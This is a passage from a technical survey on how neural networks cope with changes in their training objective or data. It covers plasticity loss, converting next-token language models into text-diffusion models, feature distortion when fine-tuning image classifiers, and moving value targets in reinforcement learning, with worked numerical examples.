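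Dead units don't fully explain why networks lose plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, a 2023 study, tested several suspected causes, including the number of dead units and the size of the weights, with largely negative results. Lyle and colleagues explain this by arguing that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so removing one leaves the others in place. For instance, a ReLU unit whose input is always positive just copies that input, so the network is less able to represent complicated functions. Other causes are growing weights and the size of the numbers a network has to predict. Networks first trained to predict numbers with a large constant added were worse at learning new targets later, even though nothing had shifted during the first training. Value targets in reinforcement learning can also grow large.

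Lyle and colleagues recommend combining weight decay with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The combination worked well across their artificial tasks, but it doesn't always work. Liu and Mou's four-layer network had layer normalization, and adding a penalty on squared weights, which is similar to weight decay, didn't slow its collapse. The same penalty kept training accuracy nearly perfect in a larger image network, ResNet-18. Resetting inactive neurons helped somewhat with images but did poorly on language tasks. Spectral regularization, a 2025 method that limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, did well on language but was unstable on images.

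### When the world changes gradually

All of these tests replace one task with another all at once. Lyle and colleagues instead varied the fraction of CIFAR-10 labels they redrew at a time. They redrew smaller fractions more often, so that the total amount of relabelling stayed the same. Redrawing 1 percent at a time did minimal harm. Redrawing 10 percent caused a rapid decline, and larger fractions made it steeper.

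Liu and Mou tested three ways of moving gradually from one task to the next. For random labels, they faded each old label into equal probabilities for all classes and then faded in the new one. For scrambled pixels, they averaged the old and new versions of each image. Their more general method, task sampling, trains on a mixture with a growing share of examples from the new task. On the handwritten digits with random labels, abrupt changes caused a significant drop in accuracy after 20 tasks. Splitting each change into two steps reduced the drop, and using fifty small steps kept accuracy nearly perfect. In a text task, where a small language model had to learn a new cipher each time, abrupt changes caused trouble after 12 tasks, and fifty small steps again prevented it. Plasticity loss is therefore partly a product of the abrupt task changes in the benchmarks that researchers use to study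 it. Even with gradual change, Liu and Mou still saw a minor loss on the digits after task 35.

They also prove that plasticity survives any amount of change if each step is small enough. The proof assumes that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the last one, so that a good solution always lies near the old one. Much of the result depends on that assumption, and their own experiments do not always meet it, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. For example, if two pixels trade places by averaging, both show the same value halfway through, and no invertible change of the weights can restore the difference between them.

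Task sampling is nearly the same as loss smoothing. If a share α of the examples in a dataset are new, the average loss is (1 − α) times the old loss plus α times the new loss, which is Patil and colleagues' formula. They describe Liu and Mou's approach as a set of data-specific heuristics, but that description fits only the label fading and image averaging. Liu and Mou's results therefore give some independent support to loss smoothing, at least for small networks and artificial tasks.

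The two papers seem to disagree about the speed of the transition because they measured different things. Liu and Mou found that finer steps were always better, but they made the transition finer by adding intermediate tasks between the old task and the new one. Patil and colleagues found that a long ramp hurts, but they fixed the budget at 20,000 steps per task, so a longer ramp left fewer steps for training entirely on the new task.

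## Turning a next-token model into a text-diffusion model

The CIFAR-10 experiments changed the inputs or the labels and kept the loss function fixed. Turning a next-token model into a text-diffusion model is nearly the opposite case, because the training objective changes while the text can stay the same. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A text-diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order and often several at a time. This can make it faster, and it can also fill a gap in the middle of a text. Training a text-diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

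### Two losses on one sentence

Take the sentence "The chef burned the toast" and count each word as one token. For a text of L tokens, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model predicts "The" from nothing, "chef" from "The", "burned" from "The chef", and so on. If it gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is one in a million. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that product, or 13.8.

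Masked diffusion, which most of these conversions use, replaces random tokens with a special blank token. For each text, training draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. With x̃ for the partly hidden text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde{x}}\Big[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

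Suppose t is 0.4 and the third and fifth words are hidden, leaving "The chef □ the □". The model predicts "burned" and "toast" separately, each from all three visible words. Only these two predictions count toward the loss. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.05, their negative log-probabilities sum to 6.0, and dividing by 0.4 gives a loss of 15.0.

The number of hidden words averages 5t, so dividing by t gives every masking rate the same total weight. It also ties the two losses together. Consider the prediction of "burned" when only "The" and "chef" are visible. Three words are hidden and two are not, so over all masking rates this prediction has a weight of

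$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,t^3(1-t)^2\,dt = \frac{1}{30}$$

If the five words appeared one at a time in a random order, the chance that exactly "The" and "chef" came before "burned" would also be 1/30. The two probabilities match for every word and every set of visible words. The masked loss is therefore the next-token loss averaged over all 120 possible orders, while ordinary next-token prediction uses only one. The five predictions in that order make up about 11 percent of the total weight in the new loss. For a text of 100 tokens, the share is 0.02 percent. *Efficient-DLM* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high cost of training diffusion models from scratch to this need to learn every order.

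### What a direct switch disturbs

These models are transformers, networks that compute a list of numbers for each position in the text, layer by layer. Attention lets one position use the numbers from others. In an autoregressive model, a causal mask blocks all later positions. Without it, the model could predict "burned" by copying it from the next position. A diffusion model doesn't need the mask, since the blanks already hide the answers, and it has to use the words on the right. But removing the mask changes the numbers even at visible words. The numbers for "chef" used to depend only on "The chef", and now they also depend on "the" and on the blanks, so each later layer receives inputs unlike any from its training.

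In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) converted a next-token model with one billion weights into a text-diffusion model. The loss was high at first, which they attribute to the change in attention, but it stayed below that of a model trained from scratch throughout 200 billion tokens of training.

The two kinds of model also differ in which word each position predicts. In an autoregressive model, the output at "chef" predicts the next word, "burned". A diffusion model normally predicts each hidden word at its own blank, so the output at the third position has to change from predicting the fourth word to predicting the third. Developers can avoid this change by keeping the output shift and reading the prediction for each blank from the position before it.

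The factor 1/t changes the size of the gradients. A word hidden at a masking rate of 0.02 has a weight of 50, while a word hidden at 0.9 has a weight of 1.1. With five words and a rate of 0.02, nothing is hidden nine times out of ten, and otherwise a single word usually gets fifty times its normal weight. Longer texts even this out somewhat. During supervised fine-tuning, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, excluded extreme masking rates because they make gradients noisy and teach the model little. Ye and colleagues replaced 1/t with a weight for each hidden word that grows with the number of visible words near it:

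$$w_n = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ \text{visible}} p\,(1-p)^{|n-i|-1}$$

With p = 0.5, "burned" in the example gets a weight of 0.63 and "toast" gets 0.34, because "burned" has a visible neighbour on both sides. Under 1/t, both got 2.5. Bie and colleagues also tried this weighting but found that it mattered less than preventing attention between unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence. The causal mask had only prevented earlier documents from attending to later ones.

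The blank token itself can destabilize training. Bie and colleagues found that its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, had shrunk toward zero during next-token training because the token never occurred. When they began hiding many words at once, the gradients could explode. A likely reason is that transformers rescale embeddings to a standard size, which makes the output extremely sensitive to small changes in an embedding that is almost zero. Giving the blank a fresh random embedding risked disrupting the other weights, so they instead added random noise to the existing one during the first iterations. *BYOD* (2026) reuses a token already in the model's vocabulary rather than adding a new one.

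### Loosening the attention mask

*Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (Gong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) converted GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 127 million to 7 billion parameters into DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA. The conversion took fewer than 200 billion tokens of further training. It kept the output shift and gradually loosened the causal mask.

*UNIFUSION* (2026), which converts models to a related kind of diffusion, gives an explicit formula for such a schedule. At update k, position i may always use positions up to and including itself, and it may use each later position with probability

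$$\gamma_k = \min(k/K,\,1)$$

where K is the length of the ramp. Halfway through, "The" can use about two of the four words after it, and a different random selection at each update. The ramp has the same form as the one in Patil and colleagues' loss smoothing, but it acts on the attention instead of the loss.

*From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) objects that a random selection of future words gives the model incomplete and possibly misleading context, unlike any it will have in use. Gong and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. When they removed parts of their method one at a time, they found that the output shift mattered but the gradual loosening made little difference. *TESS 2* (2025) turned the causal mask off from the start, and according to Bie and colleagues, so did RND1, although it had to limit the updates to some layers to keep the model's factual knowledge.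 Ye and colleagues found that too high a learning rate quickly destroyed the knowledge in the original weights, while too low a rate kept the model from learning diffusion.

These results count against the idea that abruptness itself causes most of the damage. A model can apparently tolerate a sudden change in attention if the updates that follow are small enough, much as warm-up alone was enough when the pixels were scrambled.

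Other methods make more use of the original model. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) removes the causal mask but keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, and trains the converted model to match the teacher's internal representations. *BYOD* freezes all the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Some adjustment inside the network seems necessary. When *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) froze the original layers in its own method, perplexity rose by 149 points after 10,000 steps. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under a language model, and lower is better.

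### Growing the blocks

Block diffusion divides the text into blocks, and each word attends to every word in its own block and in earlier blocks. With blocks of two words, the model reconstructs "burned the" from "The chef" and any word of the pair that is still visible. With blocks of one word, the masked loss reduces to next-token prediction, because each word is hidden with probability t and weighted by 1/t when hidden, so its expected weight is 1. Increasing the block size therefore moves the objective in steps from next-token prediction to masked diffusion, and each step gives a usable language model.

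Bie and colleagues converted two Ling models, with 16 billion and 100 billion weights, by changing the block size during training. They raised it from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, the length of the whole training sequence, and did most of the training at that size. Then they reduced it in steps to about 32. Small blocks make the model faster to use, because it can store its computations for finished blocks. But they slow training, because each sequence must include an intact copy of the text as well as a partly hidden one, so that each block can draw on intact earlier blocks. When one block covers the whole sequence, there are no earlier blocks, so the intact copy is unnecessary.

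Bie and colleagues say that switching directly often makes training unstable and severely damages what the model had learned. But they support the staged schedule with the quality of the finished models rather than a comparison with a model that they switched directly.

Fu and colleagues made more controlled comparisons by converting Qwen2.5 1.5B in several ways, with 50 billion tokens of training each, and testing the results on six sets of coding and mathematics problems. The original model averaged 41.8 percent. Conversion with attention in both directions across the whole text reached 19.3 percent at best. Conversion with blocks of 16 tokens reached 28.2 percent when the earlier blocks also contained blanks, and 37.7 percent when they were intact. Doubling the training with blanks in the earlier blocks did not improve accuracy, which was 27.7 percent.

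Their explanation is that attention in blocks stays closer to the original causal attention, so the weights have to change less. The weights changed most under full attention, and larger blocks generally changed them more. But weight changes can't fully explain the results, because very small blocks also did worse than medium ones. The best block size for training was 16 tokens for the 1.5B model and 64 for a 4B model. Intact earlier blocks also help because they match how the model generates text, finishing each block before starting the next.

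Fu and colleagues also found that a training objective closer to the old one isn't always more useful. Converted models still tend to fill in blanks from left to right, so the researchers made blanks more likely toward the end of each block as the masking rate fell. This raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 60.3 to 62.0 percent. When they always hid the last tokens of a block, accuracy fell to 38.2 percent. This is closer to next-token prediction, because every visible word lies to the left of the blanks, but it doesn't teach the model to use words on the right.

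Full attention may have done so much worse partly because training was short. Ye and colleagues also used full attention in Dream 7B, but they trained it on 580 billion tokens, and it scored close to the model they started from. For conversions with limited training, blocks look safer.

### Whether to keep the output shift

The studies disagree on whether the output shift helps. Gong and colleagues found that it mattered, Ye and colleagues adopted it, and *TESS 2* reports that it speeds up convergence. Fu and colleagues found that removing it raised accuracy slightly in every comparison, from 18.1 to 19.3 percent with full attention, from 37.7 to 38.4 percent with intact blocks, and from 59.0 to 60.3 percent in the 4B model. They suggest that with the shift, the model has to work out the word at a blank position and predict the next one at the same time.

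Both findings can be true, because keeping the shift reduces how much the model must relearn at the start, which matters less as training goes on. The differences of about one point are also small enough that the choice probably matters little in a long conversion.

### What the converted models gained and lost

Starting from an autoregressive model works better than starting from random weights. Dream 7B scored 69.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 57.9 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, scored 65.9 and 32.9 percent. Ye and colleagues point out that Dream used a quarter as much training data, but this leaves out the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5 7B, the model it started from. Anyone who already has such a model still saves training data. In Yao and colleagues' smaller experiment, a converted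 GPT-2 reached a perplexity below 50 in 8,000 steps, while a diffusion model trained from scratch took about 350,000, though the two models differed in size.

The comparison with the original model is a harder test. The table gives average scores in percent. Each group used its own set of tests, so the averages can be compared only within a row. The Dream row averages the thirteen non-planning tests.

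| Original model | Converted model | Conversion tokens | Original score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B | 580 billion | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Efficient-DLM 1.5B | 300 billion | 54.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Efficient-DLM 4B | 300 billion | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Efficient-DLM 8B | 500 billion | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | Not stated | 65.8 | 64.3 |
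| Ling-flash-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-flash | Not stated | 72.2 | 73.2 |

The Efficient-DLM scores were measured with the model filling in one token at a time. When the 8B model filled in an average of 2.7 tokens at a time, it generated 110 tokens per second, compared with 43 for Qwen3 8B, but its average score fell to 70.9 percent.

Some individual test scores changed much more than the averages. Dream 7B scored lower than its original on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9 percent, down from 63.9) and on a second programming test (56.2 percent, down from 63.6), but its score on Sudoku puzzles rose from 21 to 81 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are inherently better at problems with several constraints, where a model that writes from left to right can commit to a number too early. LLaDA2.0-mini's result on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that also require combining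 many constraints, makes this less certain. It scored 64.2 percent, while its original scored 79.9 percent.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the internal pathways of two 7-billion-parameter models with those of their converted versions. On tasks that depend mainly on the preceding text, the converted models largely used the same pathways as the originals. On tasks with constraints across the whole answer, the pathways had changed much more, and the relevant computation had moved to earlier layers. Conversion therefore seems to keep the old computation where it still works and rebuild it where later text matters.

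### Whether only the loss changed

The scores in the table don't measure the effect of the new loss alone, because the converted models also trained on additional text, which can hide damage from the conversion or add to it. Ye and colleagues used only public datasets, which differ from the data behind Qwen2.5. Gong and colleagues chose their corpora to limit this kind of difference. LLaDA2.0 also went through its own fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences.

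Yao and colleagues ran the missing control. They trained GPT-2 Medium further on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, once with the next-token loss and once as a diffusion model, using the same amount of computation. Perplexity fell from 28.9 to 18.9 with the next-token loss, but only to 28.7 with diffusion. The harm from conversion was therefore mostly lost improvement, which a comparison with the original model alone would not show. It is unclear whether the same is true of the larger models, although the gap between Yao and colleagues' two versions narrowed from 14.1 points at their smallest size to 2.0 at the third of four sizes, the largest with a control.

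Even when the text is identical, whether only the loss has changed depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole sentence, hiding words is a step inside the loss function, and conversion is a loss shift. If the input is whatever the network receives, "The chef □ the □" is a new kind of input, and the loss has hardly shifted, because both objectives use cross-entropy and the factor 1/t only reweights the examples. Dropping the output shift also changes the signal, because the right answer at the third position changes from "the" to "burned". The new attention pattern is a separate kind of change, because it alters how the network computes its output from the same weights and text.

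Yao and colleagues compared two ways of converting GPT-2 Medium, using the same starting weights, text, loss and number of steps. Attention in both directions everywhere gave a perplexity of 34.1. Keeping the causal mask within the prompt, and allowing attention in both directions only within the text to be filled in, gave 28.7. The gap between full attention and the model that kept its old loss was 15.2 points, and at least 5.4 of those came from the choice of attention. The other 9.8 came from some combination of the new loss, the blanks and the remaining change in attention, which this experiment can't separate.

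## Moving a pretrained image classifier to new pictures and new classes

When engineers move an image classifier to a new job, they usually change both the pictures and the classes, whereas the conversions to text diffusion could leave the training text unchanged. The inputs and learning signals therefore change together, while the loss is still cross-entropy. The old output layer has a row of weights for each old class but none for the new classes, so engineers add a new output layer with random weights. The layers below it keep their pretrained weights and turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, which the output layer uses to compute a score for each class.

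At the start of the target phase, the features may be very good, but the new output layer has random weights, so its scores are meaningless. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 345 new classes, the cross-entropy is ln 345, or about 5.8. Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, recorded this high initial loss in a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When the network went on to learn 365 kinds of places in five groups, its loss jumped at the start of each group. They had frozen the feature layers, so the random output weights alone caused the jumps. Naive fine-tuning freezes nothing, so the same errors also change the features.

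### How a bad output layer distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, called this feature distortion and worked out when it does harm. A network with three weights is enough to show it:

$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are pretrained feature weights and v is the new output weight. The true rule is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 1 would make the network correct. But v starts at 0.1, and the only target example is the input (1, 0) with label 1.

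Take half the squared error as the loss and let the steps of gradient descent become extremely small, a limit known as gradient flow. The weights then change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (1 - vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = (1 - vb_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

The weight b₂ never changes, because x₂ is zero in the training data. Both v and b₁ grow, since raising either one reduces the error. The growth rate of v times v equals the growth rate of b₁ times b₁, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27.

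The network now fits its training example perfectly, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the unseen input (0, 1). The output weight stopped at 0.79 because b₁ had grown to 1.27, which was enough to fit the training example, while b₂ had not changed. If b₂ had also grown to 1.27, the same output weight would have been right for every input. The error comes from the change in the ratio between the feature weights, not from the change in their size. The surgical fine-tuning example ended at nearly the same numbers for the opposite reason, because a feature weight started too small.

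Learning-rate warm-up would not help, because the steps are already as small as they can be. Stopping early would not help either, because the prediction for (0, 1) climbs from 0.1 to 0.79 without reaching the correct value of 1. A better starting value for v does help. The final prediction for (0, 1) is 0.83 if v starts at 0.5 and 0.95 if it starts at 0.9. Fitting v alone first makes the prediction exactly 1, and full fine-tuning then changes nothing because the error is already zero.

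Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with many features. The gradient changes the features only in directions that the target inputs cover. The test error stays above zero throughout training if the output layer starts out wrong, the pretrained features are good enough, and the test data include directions that the target inputs don't cover. Fitting the output layer first keeps the test error at zero if the features are perfect, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, which are the usual case.

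### Fitting the output layer first

To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, training only the output layer, and doing both in sequence. They measured in-distribution accuracy, on new pictures from the same source as the target training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy, on pictures of the same classes from a different source. In DomainNet, for example, the networks trained on sketches and were tested on paintings, clip art and photographs. In another dataset, they trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe. The averages cover six target datasets and ten shifted test sets, and all numbers are percentages.

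| Method | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | DomainNet, other styles | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Output layer, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning scored two points higher in-distribution than training only the output layer, but seven points lower out-of-distribution. Three of the ten out-of-distribution test sets, DomainNet and two difficult variants of ImageNet, accounted for nearly 90 percent of that seven-point gap. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original training data, so the average gap depends heavily on which shifts are included. The advantage of the two-step method is more consistent. It did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on all ten shifted test sets, and it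 added little computation.

Training only the output layer can leave a network unable to fit the target data. Suppose the target data for the three-weight network contain (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 2. With b₁ and b₂ frozen at 1, the network must give both inputs the same prediction, and the best single prediction is 1.5. Full fine-tuning can raise b₂ and fit both labels.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether distortion was the cause. They stopped full fine-tuning when accuracy on the shifted pictures was highest, which nobody could do in practice. It still averaged 61.3 percent, while training only the output layer, with the stopping point chosen in the same way, averaged 67.1. They also measured how far each picture's features had moved on Living-17, the dataset with new subtypes of animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and 0.0167 for shifted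 ones. In the three-weight network, features outside the training data don't move, so distortion in real networks is much less clear-cut than in the theory. Fitting the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that the random output layer causes most of the movement.

Fitting the output layer doesn't have to take a separate round of training. Harun and Kanan compute starting weights for new classes directly from the features, using the formula for least squares:

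$$W = YZ^{\top}(ZZ^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Each column of Z holds the features of one picture, the matching column of Y marks its class with a 1, and λ is a small penalty on large weights. In the three-weight network, the feature of the input (1, 0) is 1 and its label is 1, so the formula gives v = 1/(1 + λ), close to the correct value of 1. In the paper's experiments, these weights avoided the jumps in the loss and sped up learning.

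### When the pretrained features are poor or incomplete

Protecting pretrained features makes sense only if the features are good. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 comparison with an older pretrained network that had scored ten percent worse on ImageNet. This time, full fine-tuning was more accurate on the shifted pictures as well, at 71 percent versus 66 percent for training only the output layer.

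A result on another remedy, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, fits this condition. Averaging pulls the features halfway back toward those of the original model. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that it improved out-of-distribution accuracy for every fine-tuning method on DomainNet, where the pretrained model already did well. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs where the pretrained model did poorly, the methods worked better without averaging.

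The trade-off is not universal either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that out-of-distribution accuracy stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning and closely tracked ordinary accuracy, as one would expect from shifts like CIFAR-10.1. The gradient argument is still in use, for instance in *FACT* (2026), a framework for choosing which pictures to fine-tune on.

A more serious limit appears when the old features are good but one is missing. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies labels that are the sum of several ReLU features. The pretrained network has all of them except one, plus a nearly unused unit that could learn the last. Fitting the output layer first gives the wrong weights here, because the known features partly compensate for the missing one. Suppose there is one known and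 one missing feature, their directions are perpendicular, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The two features are then independent, but both have a positive average because ReLU outputs are never negative, so extra weight on the known feature can make up for part of the missing one's average. If the unused unit contributes nothing, the best output weight for the known feature is 1 + 1/π, or about 1.32, although its true weight is 1. Once full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, that weight must fall again, and the known feature changes too.

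A small simulation with 20 known features, 500 input numbers and 4,000 training examples confirmed this. The two-step method did well in the first passes through the data, then got worse. By the end it had distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning had, so fitting the output layer first only delayed the damage.

Two other methods learned the new feature and kept the old ones. One gives the feature layers a much lower learning rate than the output layer. In the three-weight network, a tenfold difference in learning rates raises the final prediction for (0, 1) from 0.79 to 0.96, because v does most of the adapting before b₁ changes much. The unused unit can still learn quickly. Its incoming weights are tiny and its output weight grows large, so the gradient on the incoming weights is large relative to their size, and they change direction much faster than those of the established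 features. Boursier and Flammarion prove that in the extreme case where the output layer adapts instantly, the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension but not with the number of features already known. The proof also assumes that the features are perpendicular and that the input dimension is large compared with the square of the number of known features.

The other method penalizes the squared distance between the feature weights and their pretrained values. In the three-weight network, only v = 1 and b₁ = 1 make both the loss and the penalty zero. In the simulation, the method worked well when the penalty covered only the feature layer. It worked much worse when the penalty also covered the output layer, whose weights have to change. Both methods needed many more passes through the data than full fine-tuning.

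Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse on Living-17, where fitting the output layer first beat both a penalty and a higher learning rate for the output layer. The two results are compatible if Living-17 needs hardly any new features, which seems likely because training the output layer alone reached 96.5 percent in-distribution. For a target that does need new features, the simulation suggests training the feature layers more slowly, but so far the evidence comes from a two-layer network with artificial data.

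### From ImageNet to DomainNet

Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy only on the new task, but Patil and colleagues also measured it on the old one. They used a vision transformer (which treats patches of a picture as tokens) pretrained on ImageNet. They kept its 1,000-class output layer and added a randomly initialized one for the 345 classes of DomainNet, so both layers used the same features. DomainNet has six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. In each run, they trained the model on one domain for 60 passes through the data, then tested it on new pictures from that domain and on ImageNet. Three random seeds per domain gave 18 runs per method, and the scores below are averages over the middle half of those runs.

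Naive fine-tuning reached 75.93 percent on DomainNet but only 14.01 percent on ImageNet. Constant replay weighted the ImageNet and DomainNet losses equally throughout training, while loss smoothing gradually shifted weight from the ImageNet loss to the DomainNet loss. Patil and colleagues also tried both methods with the ImageNet loss used only in the first part of training, followed by training on DomainNet alone.

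| Share of training with ImageNet loss | DomainNet, smoothing | DomainNet, replay | ImageNet, smoothing | ImageNet, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.13 | 76.09 | 50.33 | 51.50 |
| 10% | 76.20 | 76.02 | 68.28 | 68.18 |
| 25% | 76.23 | 76.06 | 78.84 | 79.01 |
| 50% | 76.34 | 76.09 | 82.45 | 82.53 |
| 75% | 76.40 | 76.16 | 83.43 | 83.60 |
| 100% | 76.42 | 76.22 | 83.86 | 83.90 |

DomainNet accuracy varies by only half a point across the methods, while ImageNet accuracy varies by 70 points. An engineer who tested only the new task would see little of the damage and have little reason to prefer one method over another. Kumar and colleagues also found that fully fine-tuned networks did much worse on DomainNet styles they had not trained on, a harm that testing on the training styles would miss.

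Replay and smoothing of equal duration give the old loss about the same average weight, because a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0 also averages 0.5. They preserved ImageNet performance almost equally well, with replay slightly ahead at five of the six durations. Smoothing was ahead on DomainNet at every duration, by 0.04 to 0.25 points. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap only at the shortest duration, but they are rough because there were only three seeds. Patil and colleagues conclude that fading out the old loss works better than holding it constant and then dropping it. The full-length runs suggest that the abrupt drop is not the whole explanation, because constant replay kept the old loss throughout those runs and still finished 0.20 points behind. A difference that small would not matter for most purposes, and keeping some ImageNet data is far more important than the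 schedule.

The shortest runs used ImageNet data for only three passes and then trained on DomainNet alone for 57, yet they kept about 50 percent on ImageNet, compared with 14 percent for naive fine-tuning. So much of the harm depends on what happens at the very start, as we would expect if the random output layer were responsible. The optimizer may also matter. Patil and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. The new output layer gets its gradient only from the DomainNet loss, so it can learn at nearly full speed even when that loss has a small weight, while the shared layers mostly follow the ImageNet gradient. Early smoothing may therefore work much like fitting the output layer first, but without a run that did this, we cannot tell how much of the benefit needs ImageNet data at all.

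Longer smoothing helped on both tasks, whereas a ramp that filled the whole phase had hurt performance in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In those experiments, the old and new tasks needed conflicting weights in the same output layer or first layer. Here each task has its own output layer, and features that work for ImageNet photographs are also useful for DomainNet.

### Whether the old features survive

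The network may retain most of what it learned even though its accuracy on ImageNet is 14 percent. The DomainNet loss sends no gradient to the ImageNet output layer, so that layer stayed nearly unchanged while the features beneath it moved, and it may no longer fit them. To distinguish this mismatch from a loss of the features themselves, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, train a new output layer for the old task on the frozen features. They call a loss of accuracy shallow forgetting if the new layer can recover it, and deep forgetting if the features no longer separate the classes.

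Suppose that in the three-weight network, an old output weight of 1 was right for the source task. If fine-tuning had raised both feature weights to 1.27, every old prediction would be 27 percent too high, and a new output weight of 0.79 would correct them all, so the forgetting would be shallow. Fine-tuning actually changed the feature weights to (1.27, 1). No single output weight is now right for both inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so some of the forgetting is deep.

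Lanzillotta and colleagues found hardly any deep forgetting in pretrained networks, even when training included very little old data. This suggests that much of the lost ImageNet accuracy could be recoverable. But they also found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of forgetting when each task had its own output layer, as in the DomainNet experiment, which suggests that less of it could be. Patil and colleagues did not retrain the ImageNet output layer, so it is unclear how much of the drop from about 84 to 14 percent was due to deep forgetting.

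A uniform stretch can move features far without making any class harder to recognize. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) found that forgetting in fine-tuned vision models correlated strongly with a measure of change in the whole distribution of features, and less well with the ordinary distance between old and new features. Its method therefore tries to preserve which pictures are neighbours in feature space, rather than the exact position of each one, and it significantly reduced forgetting on other tasks.

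Lanzillotta and colleagues found that storing a few old examples was enough to keep the classes separable in the features, but keeping the old output layer accurate took far more. With few examples, many different output layers classify all the stored pictures correctly, but most of them misplace the boundaries between classes for pictures that were not stored. An engineer who can store only a few old pictures may therefore do better to use them to protect the features, and then correct the output layer separately.

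## Online reinforcement learning, where inputs and targets move as the agent learns

In the cases so far, an engineer decided when one phase ended and the next began. When an agent learns from its own actions, its inputs and learning signals keep changing without such clear boundaries, even in a game with fixed rules. As its policy improves, the agent reaches situations a beginner would never reach, so the inputs change. The learning signals change because they come partly from the agent's own estimates, which training keeps revising. The form of the loss usually stays the same.

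### How value targets move

A state is the situation an agent is in, such as the position and speed of every joint of a robot. The value of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards for every state, and an action-value function gives it for every action in every state. In practice, a neural network, often called the critic, estimates these values.

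The direct way to learn a value is to play to the end and add up the rewards, which is slow and gives noisy results. Most algorithms bootstrap instead, which means that they learn from one step of experience plus the critic's own estimate for the next state s′:

$$y = r + \gamma\,V_\theta(s')$$

The loss is the squared difference between this bootstrapped target y and the estimate for the current state. Gradient descent treats y as a fixed label, although y depends on the weights θ.

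Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 50. The target is then 50.5. If further training raises that estimate to 60, the target rises by 9.9 to 60.4, even though the state, action, reward and next state haven't changed. If the critic's estimate for the current state stays at 50.4, its error grows from 0.1 to 10.

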